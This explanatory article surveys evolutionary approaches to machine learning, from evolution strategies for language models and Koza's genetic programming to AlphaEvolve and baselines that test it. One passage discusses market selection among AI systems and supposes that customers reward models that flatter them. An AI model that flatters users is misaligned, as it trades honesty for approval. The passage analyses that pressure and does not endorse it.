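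Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In one test, the network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. When they averaged the networks from 100 runs of mutation, each number was nearly identical to its counterpart in the network that gradient descent produced.

The result requires that the loss depend only on the weights (and on fixed data) and that the mutations be small enough for the loss to be nearly linear over the distance they cover. When β is finite, β times the change in loss must also be small. With larger mutations the network can still learn, but by a different path, and with very large ones it stops learning in any reasonable time. The proof does not cover populations that exchange material or mutations that alter a network's layout.

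Even when a mutation method follows the same path as gradient descent, it may need more computation. In a network of 7,489 weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 87σ. If the program rejects every mutation that increases the loss, an accepted one moves the network only about 0.8σ downhill on average. Nearly all of the movement is sideways, so the program needs many trials to make the progress that gradient descent makes with a single calculation.

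### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Since 2025 several groups have trained language models with billions of weights by making random changes to the weights, although the arithmetic above suggests that this should be hopeless. Nearly all start from a model already trained with gradient descent and improve it at reasoning tasks. The usual alternative is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely.

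In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) altered every weight of seven models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies per round. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. On a 3-billion-weight model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while GRPO reached 32.5 percent.

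Later comparisons did not find such a large lead for evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO beat evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gap as three or four points, but on Countdown one model scored 15.2 percent with evolution strategies and 37.6 percent with GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a 4-billion-weight model, and evolution strategies scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks after 300 rounds. The ranking evidently depends on the model, the task and the settings, so Qiu's result does not establish a general advantage.

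*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, using equal computation for each and giving the models one try or many at each problem. GRPO gained more on a single try, while evolution strategies did better when one correct answer in 16 or 32 tries was enough. In the easier of the paper's two settings, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons, apparently because the model had concentrated on a narrower range of answers.

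The computing time needed to evolve large networks has fallen quickly. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speedup for large populations with EGGROLL, a method that builds each random change to a weight matrix from two thin matrices so that thousands of altered networks can share most of their arithmetic. In 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on the 2025 AIME.

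EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once added and once subtracted. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) tested each change only once and compared its score with the average of the others, which left time for more rounds. After about 29 hours on two processors, a 14-billion-weight model trained this way scored 52.8 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 44.7 percent for the original method in the same time. When both methods used the same number of tests, the difference nearly vanished.

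Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies per round. The model, which computes only with whole numbers, predicted text slightly better than a small model of a different design trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but its training took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

Thirty copies suffice for billions of weights, although a formula from Kaya and Hashemi, which treats the score as locally linear, implies that a gradient estimate from 30 random directions is almost pure noise. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the estimate's squared error is more than 500,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Hoy and colleagues argue that most of this noise does not harm performance on the task, because most directions in a large trained network barely affect it. The weights take a random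 walk in those directions but move steadily in the few that matter.

Their theory predicts that the squared distance of the walk is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. Their settings (α = 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies) give a predicted distance of 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 rounds on four tasks, the predicted distance is 173, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.84 over the same four tasks.

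This drift might damage a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an older task fall by about 10 percent while the new skill had stopped improving. In Hoy's experiment, evolution strategies lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO raised it slightly, but evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. Ba and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on small training sets rather than to the distance moved. Abdi's and Hoy's experiments both used 200 examples per task, and with suitable settings Ba's models moved far and kept most of their other abilities.

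### Is gradient descent evolutionary?

One reason to count gradient descent as evolutionary or quasi-evolutionary is that it follows the path that blind mutation and selection would take on average, if the mutations were small enough. The gradient can also be read as the selection term in Price's equation for an imaginary population of slightly different variants. Kaya and Hashemi tested how closely the two methods agree on small blocks of weights in a language model. The average over 8,192 random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the calculated gradient, where 1 means the same direction. They perturbed only 256 weights at a time, so the result does not establish whether the agreement holds when billions change together.

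Learning algorithms also resemble evolution in a broader sense. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information and notes that many authors had found formal links between it and learning algorithms. Gradient descent also accumulates information, since each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, and no one designs the result.

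The case against calling gradient descent evolutionary is that it has no variants. It calculates one change and makes it, without producing, scoring or discarding alternatives. A single network fails Lewontin's first condition, variation among individuals. Its covariance term in the Price equation is zero, so all of its improvement falls in the term for change during copying.

The formal equivalence does not show that gradient descent is evolutionary. Whitelam and colleagues adapted it from a result that random trial moves reproduce the motion of a particle drifting through a fluid under a force. If following the same average path as an evolutionary method made gradient descent evolutionary, the particle would be evolving too. The two methods follow that path by different means, which affect how much computation they need, how noisy they are and what kinds of score they can use.

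The case against calling gradient descent on a single network evolutionary is stronger than the case for it. The method is at the far end of the quasi-evolutionary range because the gradient guides every change and there is no selection. Ordinary gradient descent keeps each step without checking whether it helped. An engineer who saves several versions during training and continues from the best one adds a little selection from outside.

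### Populations, engineers and markets

*Population-based training*, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds selection to gradient descent. Many networks train at the same time. At intervals, the weak ones copy the weights and training settings of the strong ones, and the program randomly alters the copied settings. If two networks score 50 and 60, replacing the weaker with a copy of the stronger raises the average by 5 points. If further training then adds 4 points to each, the average has risen by 9 points, 5 of them from selection. The method meets all of Lewontin's conditions, though gradient descent guides most of the changes to the weights.

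An engineer who trains five models, picks the best and builds the next five from it supplies variation, selection and inheritance by hand. If the engineer trains each new network from scratch but reuses the winner's data and training recipe, the recipe evolves rather than the weights. If the engineer releases the winner and designs its successor without using anything from it, there has been one round of selection and no inheritance. Most real projects fall between these cases, and engineers choose their changes deliberately, so the process is quasi-evolutionary at best. It closely resembles Turing's plan for the child machine.

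Markets are the hardest case to classify. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and militaries subjects AI systems to natural selection. Companies offer different models, customers prefer some of them, and developers build later models by extending or imitating the successful ones. As in biology, a model's fitness is the number of successors it leaves.

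The conditions probably hold, but selection may still be weak. If a model sells because it is cheap or comes with popular software, its other traits have little to do with its success. Chance also matters a great deal because there are few companies and few generations.

Developers can also work against the market. Suppose customers favor models that flatter them, and this preference alone would raise average flattery by 1 point per generation. If developers remove 1.5 points whenever they build a successor, flattery falls by 0.5 points per generation. Predicting what a market will produce therefore requires estimating both what customers reward and what developers change.

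## Evolving programs by random change and recombination

Competing developers choose most of their changes deliberately, but in 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, used random changes to improve a computer program. He explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* that people who want a machine to translate languages or run an organization can either reduce the work to an exact science and program it, or build a machine that works "without being told precisely how."

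*A Learning Machine* (1958) reports Friedberg's first results with Herman, a very simple computer that he simulated on an IBM 704. He also simulated a Teacher that judged Herman's results and a Learner that altered its program. Each program had 64 instructions. In one task, Herman had to read two stored bits and write a 1 in a certain place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. The Learner tried many programs, and for each of the 64 locations it favored the instruction that had most often accompanied success.

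The machine solved a few extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as blind guessing, which tries a new random program each time. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was not satisfied with how it succeeded, and that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the discoverer of static cling was to radio.

One cause was that the Learner changed only one instruction at a time. Changing one instruction in a failed program nearly always produces another failed program, so the machine spent most of its trials on near-copies of programs that did not work. The 100-bit string had a much milder form of the same problem when its score gave no credit for partial success.

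The other cause was that the success or failure of a whole program reveals little about any one instruction. An instruction that copies a bit from location 5 is useful only if another instruction has put the right bit there. The pair deserves the credit, but the Learner scored each instruction separately.

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed how the machine generated and scored programs, and sometimes gave it a few useful instructions to start with. It then did only slightly worse than chance. They concluded that scoring helped, because machines with it generally beat machines without it. However, the changes also made the search more random, which by itself would bring the results closer to chance, and a learning mechanism should do better than chance.

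Dividing problems into parts worked better, and it required no scoring of instructions. Suppose one random program in 1,000 does the first half of a task and, independently, one in 1,000 does the second half. Searching for both at once takes about a million trials on average, while searching for each separately takes about 2,000 in total.

### Why a random edit usually breaks a program

Ordinary code is hard to evolve. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, will reject a file over one missing bracket. Code that compiles may still fail because its parts depend on each other. If one line computes a price and the next adds tax, deleting the first line makes the second useless.

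Programs are less fragile than this suggests, though. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of existing code in 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines. On average, 36.8 percent of the edited versions still passed all their tests, and even the most fragile program passed after 21.2 percent of edits.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the pass rate was only weakly related to how much of the code the tests covered. Many edits are harmless. For example, a program that sorts the left half of a list and then the right half works just as well in the opposite order.

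If each edit has a 36.8 percent chance of being harmless, independently of the others, a program that receives ten edits at once survives about one time in 22,000. A procedure that tests each edit and discards the harmful ones needs only about 27 attempts to accumulate ten harmless edits. Selection therefore makes it easy to change a program a lot without breaking it. Improving the program is harder, because most harmless edits do nothing useful.

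### Koza's program trees

The computer scientist John Koza avoided syntax errors by evolving programs in the form of trees. His team solved 81 varied problems this way in the five years before his 1992 book, *Genetic Programming*, according to Langdon's *Jaws 30* (2023).

In a program tree, the formula x × x + 3 has a plus sign at the top and two branches below it. One branch is a multiplication sign with an x on each side, and the other is the number 3. Every branch is a complete expression, so a program can replace any branch with any other and still get a valid formula. Koza also required every function to accept any value that another function might return. Ordinary division can't accept zero as a divisor, so his systems used a protected version that returns a fixed number in that case.

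The method runs the usual evolutionary cycle on a population of random trees. The user chooses the building blocks, such as +, ×, x and some constants, and the computer scores each tree by running it on sample inputs. Most new trees come from crossover, which swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. The computer also copies a few trees unchanged and mutates a few others by replacing a branch with a new random one.

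Suppose the goal is to find a formula that gives 0, 2, 6 and 12 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The score is the total error over the four points, so lower is better. Two parents happen to be x × x + 3 and x + 2. If the program swaps the 3 in the first with the x in the second, it gets these children:

| Formula | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent: x × x + 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
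| Second parent: x + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| First child: x × x + x | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Second child: 3 + 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The first child is exactly right, and the second is worse than both parents. The first parent has five places to cut and the second has three, which makes 15 possible swaps. Two of them produce the exact formula, two more produce x × x + 2, which has an error of 4, and the other 11 produce nothing better than the first parent. Crossover usually fails, but much less often than a search that writes every formula from scratch.

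### Results that compete with human work

Koza wanted a stricter standard than success on textbook problems. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* quotes a 1983 talk by Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program. Samuel said the aim of artificial intelligence was to get machines to do things that people would assume required intelligence if a human did them. Koza made this idea testable with eight criteria for a "human-competitive" result.

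A result qualifies as human-competitive if, for example, it matches or improves on a patented invention or wins a regulated contest against people. It also qualifies if a journal would publish it as new science without knowing that a machine produced it. *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* adds that a result must stand on its own merit, so the interest of artificial intelligence researchers does not count.

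*36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* lists cases that met at least one criterion for human-competitiveness, and 23 of them involve patents. Eleven of the evolved designs infringe earlier patents, and ten do the same job as a patented invention without infringing. The other two were new inventions, both general-purpose controllers, which keep a quantity such as temperature at a chosen level. They outperformed controllers tuned by rules that industry had used for most of the twentieth century. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* reports that Koza received a patent for a controller design.

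An infringing design is good evidence of reinvention, because it contains the elements that a patent office accepted as new when a person submitted them. If a design does the same job without infringing, evolution has produced a different solution. In a 2010 review, Koza found that most of the designs that duplicated a patented function did not infringe.

The list counts successes without showing how many attempts failed. People also chose each problem, the available components and the scoring method. Electrical circuits suited the method well because a simulator can calculate how a proposed circuit will behave, and the score can measure how close that behavior is to the target. Koza observed that the results generally became more numerous and more intricate as computing power increased.

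### Bloat and stalled progress

According to Langdon, the computing power available to the field grew about a millionfold in its first thirty years. Evolved programs did not become a million times more capable, and Langdon asks whether researchers are still "evolving small things."

One obstacle is *bloat*, the tendency of programs to grow without a matching gain in performance. Suppose a tree of 100 parts contains a useful formula plus a branch of 95 parts that the program multiplies by zero. A random cut will usually fall inside the useless branch, and the child will then score as well as its parent. A compact tree with the same score will more often produce children that score worse. Selection can therefore favor padding even though padding doesn't raise a program's own score.

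The usual remedy for bloat is to limit the size or depth of the trees. Another is to select for small size as well as accuracy. Either can hinder evolution if programs must grow larger before they can improve. Human programmers write bloated code too, and Langdon notes that people found unnecessary instructions in programs for the first stored-program computer.

Progress can also stall because the population becomes too uniform. Once descendants of one good tree fill the population, crossover mostly swaps similar branches.

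A less obvious cause is that computation destroys information. Suppose a branch deep in a tree calculates a number, and the program acts only if that number exceeds 100. A mutation that raises the number from 5 to 60 brings it closer to the threshold, but the output and the score stay the same. If each level of a tree passes on a change with probability 0.7, about 3 percent of the changes made ten levels down affect the output. At 50 levels, fewer than one in 50 million do. For this reason, Langdon proposes building large programs from many shallow trees with good connections to the outside.

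Many researchers now start with working software that people wrote, rather than with random trees, and evolve changes that repair bugs, save memory or reduce running time. This approach is called *genetic improvement*.

### What makes a representation evolvable

All these difficulties concern how changes in a program's code affect its behavior. The biologist Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996) that evolvability, the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement, depends critically on how the representation maps onto the finished organism or program.

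Binary numbers are a simple example. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a program must flip four bits at once to get from 7 to 8. In Gray code, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so one flip is enough. Both systems can store the same numbers, but if the best value is 8, a population stuck at 7 can escape much more easily in Gray code.

Neutral changes, which do not affect performance, can also raise evolvability. If an improvement needs two particular edits and the first alone breaks the program, both must happen together. If the first edit is neutral and selection keeps it, the second can come later, which saves as many trials as dividing a task in two did for Friedberg's machine.

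Schulte and colleagues looked for this benefit in real code. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the test that exposed the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test. Although passing does not prove that the variant is a proper repair, undirected drift had produced something useful. But they also cite research on robot movement in which periods of neutral change brought no measurable gain in evolvability.

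Duplicating a gene also allows it to change more freely, because one copy can keep working while mutations alter the other. Biologists think that myoglobin and hemoglobin, two proteins that carry oxygen, arose this way, from copies of an ancestral gene that diverged. Langdon explains that this inspired Koza's operations for changing how an evolving program divides its work among functions.

Reusable modules help because one mutation can make several coordinated changes. If a table design stores the length of each leg separately, making the table taller while keeping it level takes four matching mutations, but only one if all four legs use the same "leg" routine. Another benefit, which Wagner and Altenberg emphasized, is that a mutation inside a module affects few functions outside it, so an improvement in one place is less likely to cause damage elsewhere. Koza introduced evolving subroutines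 for reuse, and others tried shared libraries of subtrees, but Langdon judges that these attempts at modular evolution have not become established.

Some representations describe how to grow a structure instead of listing its parts. An *L-system*, named after the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer, is a set of rules for rewriting symbols repeatedly. For example, one rule might replace each twig of a plant with three twigs. After five rounds, a single twig becomes 243. A mutation to the rule changes the whole plant.

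Gregory Hornby and Jordan Pollack tested this idea in 2001 by evolving designs for tables. Designs grown from L-systems scored higher than those that listed every part. The advantage depends on the problem, because a rule that changes every table leg at once is poorly suited to adjusting just one. Jeff Clune and colleagues reported in 2011 that a growth-like encoding for neural networks beat a direct one on regular problems, but that its lead shrank as the problems became more irregular.

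### What selection can learn in feasible time

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked in *Evolvability* (2009) which abilities selection can produce without an astronomical number of trials. He uses "evolvability" for a property of the target, whereas Wagner and Altenberg use it for a property of the representation.

In Valiant's model, an organism faces situations that n variables describe, each with the value +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation x, also +1 or −1, and the organism's current function r gives its actual response. Its performance is

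Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is the probability of situation x. A perfect function scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and tests each on a limited sample of situations. If any mutant beats the current program r by at least a set margin, one such mutant replaces it. Otherwise, either r stays or a mutant that scores about the same replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets within any chosen distance ε of a perfect score, with probability above 1 − ε, for every target in the class and from every starting point. The numbers of mutants, tests and generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε. For n = 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

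A *monotone conjunction* is a rule such as "respond if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all +1." Valiant proved that such rules are evolvable when all situations are equally likely. A mutation adds a variable, removes one or swaps one for another, so with n variables a rule has about n² possible mutants.

Suppose the target is that three-variable rule and the organism starts by always responding. It is right in one situation out of eight and scores −0.75. Requiring x₁ raises the score to 0.25. Requiring only x₄, an irrelevant variable, instead raises it to 0, because the organism then responds less often. Once the rule includes x₁, x₂ and x₃, removing x₄ raises the score from 0.875 to 1. Selection can therefore reach the target even if the rule gains an irrelevant variable along the way.

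*Parity functions*, which respond if an odd number of the variables in some subset are +1, are not evolvable under the same conditions. Two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all situations, so a guess that is wrong about one variable scores 0, the same as a guess that is wrong about 50. As in the needle-in-a-haystack problem, the score doesn't show which changes bring a guess closer to the target. The result holds for every representation.

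Yet an algorithm with access to individual examples can learn a parity function easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which variables belong to the subset, and with 100 variables, about 100 independent equations determine the answer. Selection fails because it reduces all the examples to one total. Valiant's limit covers any polynomial-time mutation procedure that receives only such totals. It does not apply to an engineer who examines particular failures or a language model that processes an error message.

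The proof that conjunctions are evolvable assumes that all situations are equally likely, and the method can get stuck if rules may also require some variables to be −1. Valiant left open whether any significant class is evolvable under every distribution. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) showed that every evolution algorithm of this kind has a version that can keep up with a target that changes slowly enough.

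Simple rules can also combine into complex ones. Valiant suggested that evolution works in stages, with the functions from one stage serving as inputs to the next. Circuits of any complexity could arise this way, provided that each stage is beneficial by itself. He inferred that living things are modular because selection can build only small pieces at a time. An engineer using this approach must therefore find a series of intermediate goals, as Friedberg and colleagues did when they divided their problems into parts.

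### AutoML-Zero and what its designers supplied

In 2020 Esteban Real, Chen Liang and two colleagues at Google tried to evolve machine learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program in their system, AutoML-Zero, had three parts: one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. Mutations inserted or removed an instruction, changed what an instruction operated on, or replaced a whole part with random instructions.

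The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, including arithmetic, trigonometry, products of vectors and matrices, and random numbers. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and ready-made machine learning components.

Even for simple tasks, a good algorithm could be as rare as one in 10^12 random candidates, so the system had to test thousands of programs per second on each processor. Evolution's advantage over random search was greater when good programs were rarer.

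In one experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks. With only one network to imitate, a program could succeed by storing that network's weights as constants. With many different networks, it had to learn the weights from examples, and evolution produced a program that trained a two-layer neural network by gradient descent.

The best evolved algorithm distinguished between pairs of image categories with about 84 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for a standard two-layer network. It multiplied inputs together, added noise to them, rescaled its gradients and averaged its weights over time. Researchers already knew these techniques, but no one had put them into the system.

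The designers had still supplied a great deal. With AutoML-Zero's operations, a program needs five instructions after setup to learn a straight-line relationship by gradient descent. It multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results, subtracts this prediction from the correct answer, scales the error, multiplies it by the inputs, and adds the result to the weights. The chance of drawing five particular operations in order from a list of 65 is about one in 1.2 billion, even before choosing the right memory locations.

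The first instruction is a vector product. Without it, a program with four inputs would need four multiplications and three additions instead, which is six more instructions. That would make the right sequence about 75 billion times rarer (65^6), although the many equivalent ways to write it would reduce this factor. The division into predicting and learning also helped, because it specified when to use the correct answers.

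AutoML-Zero's designers supplied suitable components and a framework to put them in, and evolution found how to combine them. The system therefore did not create learning from raw arithmetic, but it did more than tune a known method, since no one had specified a neural network or the rule for training it.

Later projects have used the approach in more practical settings. In 2023 a team that included Real evolved control programs that could keep a simulated four-legged robot upright after one of its legs suddenly failed. The same year, Xiangning Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved Lion, a method for training neural networks. They started from a working program, the widely used method AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Lion keeps one and changes every weight by the same amount, using the average only to choose the direction. It raised the accuracy of some image classifiers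 by up to 2 percent. The mutations were still random, but language models have since provided a way to make informed ones.

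## Language models as the source of changes

Most random edits to a program break it or do nothing useful, which limited what genetic programming could build. A language model trained on human code makes edits that look more like a programmer's. In *language-model-guided evolution*, such a model writes the altered candidates, and the rest of the evolutionary cycle stays the same.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that trains an image classifier. A language model's edit adds one letter to replace the training method Adam with a variant, AdamW, and 19 characters to add a setting that keeps the network's weights small. Typing 19 characters at random from a keyboard of 100 would produce that setting about once in 10^38 attempts.

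Koza's program trees swap whole functions instead of letters, so they would do better, but only if someone had included AdamW among the building blocks. A language model can use any method that is common enough in its training data.

The model can also change several parts of a program at once. If it introduces a variable at the top of a file, it usually uses the same name further down, whereas random mutation would have to make both changes by chance. It can use information besides the score, such as an error message, a comment or a description of the problem, so Valiant's limits on evolution do not apply to it.

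The drawback of using language models is a bias toward familiar code. They propose what programmers would probably write, so they may rarely propose something no programmer would.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to make the changes to evolving programs. They reasoned that a model whose training data includes programmers' revisions can imitate the changes people tend to make. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that each built a simulated walking robot, although the model's original training data contained no such robots.

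A year later, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the method to open problems in mathematics. One problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. A fixed program went through the points in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a line. The language model rewrote only the function that set the priorities. In eight dimensions, the best version produced a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

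According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolved only a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the language model and gained nothing from larger models.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code, and thousands of samples are enough. Its loop has seven parts, which the image classifier illustrates:

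1. *Seed program.* The user writes a complete program, which may be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Here they are the network's layout and its training settings.
2. *Evaluator.* The user also writes a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Here it trains the network and measures its accuracy.
3. *Archive.* AlphaEvolve stores scored programs in an archive. In each round it draws out one program to improve and several others as inspiration.
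4. *Prompt.* It combines these programs and their scores with instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers. In the example, an earlier program has an accuracy of 79.6 percent and the current one 86.2 percent.
5. *Proposed edit.* A language model replies with passages to find in the current program and text to replace them. Besides switching to AdamW, it doubles the number of main blocks in the network from three to six.
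6. *Scoring.* AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. The user can arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that bad candidates fail early and cheaply.
7. *Retention.* The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and later rounds can build on it.

In 2025, the language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed changes together. Flash was faster and supplied many candidates, while Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

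AlphaEvolve's archive uses ideas from two older methods to avoid filling with near-copies of one program, which would soon happen if it selected only for the highest scores. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each, so a short program can remain even if a longer one scores higher. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

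The system has variation, selection and inheritance, but its changes are guided, so it is quasi-evolutionary.

Users can also choose what to evolve. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved programs that search for solutions, rather than evolving the solutions directly. Each new program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to be good at making large improvements to poor solutions, and later ones at making fine adjustments.

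### Results and records

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the same method can multiply large matrices by dividing them into 4 × 4 grids of blocks, then dividing each block the same way. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level reduces the total by about 12 percent.

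AlphaEvolve evolved a standard program that looks for such methods by gradient descent. One improved version, which still used gradient descent, took 15 mutations. Among other things, these added noise to the search and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values.

The count of 48 seems to stand. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, but a month later Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave one that needs only fractions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) still uses 48 multiplications and brings the other operations, such as additions, down to 204. (In arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, a method with 47 multiplications already existed.)

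Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, a record at the time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, extended the work to 67 problems.

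Some of AlphaEvolve's numerical records have since been beaten, though by tiny amounts. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports 2.63598.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule for the company's data centers that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The system also found a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23 percent and shortened the whole training by 1 percent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system slightly sped up the training of the models it uses.

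A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a wider range of results:

- Changes to a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent.
- A neural network for planning electricity flows found workable solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.
- Circuits for simulating molecules on a quantum computer had a tenth of the error of earlier designs.
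- In two days AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.
- The company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 percent, which saves more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year.

AlphaEvolve also improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers in combinatorics. Most of the practical results improve something people had already built, as judged by a measure they had chosen.

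Choosing that measure can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts working with AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

### Is evolution doing the work?

AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model with an elaborate evolutionary loop, so its successes alone do not show which of them is responsible. One test is to remove the loop, ask the model for many separate programs and keep the best.

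Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared plain sampling and a simple sequential method with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The sequential method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. Neither simple method favors high-scoring programs until the final choice. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method.

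Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

On one problem, plain sampling even beat the best human result. The goal is to make a bound as small as possible for an uncertainty inequality, a mathematical relative of the uncertainty principle in physics. The best human bound was 0.3523, while AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521.

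Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could more easily search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached a bound of 0.3482. The earlier search had improved the bound by 0.0002, and this human reformulation improved it by a further 0.0039.

Hints in the prompt also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as where to place large circles and which optimization software to use. The system found its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A comparison between systems that use different prompts may therefore mostly measure the effect of the advice.

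AlphaEvolve's loop may still be useful despite these results. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, far more than plain sampling and the sequential method, which each reached 438, or ShinkaEvolve, which reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap could come from those advantages or from the loop.

### How much improvement accumulates

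If evolution produces the best program, that program should result from many successive improvements. The 100-bit string from the worked example needs dozens. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) checked this across 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems, with 100 rounds per run.

The best program was typically six edits away from the seed on mathematical problems and four on programming-contest problems. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

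Much of the progress late in the runs on the mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimization method, allowing 24 tests for each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The language model had supplied a good structure by then, and ordinary tuning could make the remaining improvements.

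They also tested whether breakthroughs depended on luck. For each of 36 record-setting programs, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the prompt, which included the programs selected in earlier rounds.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

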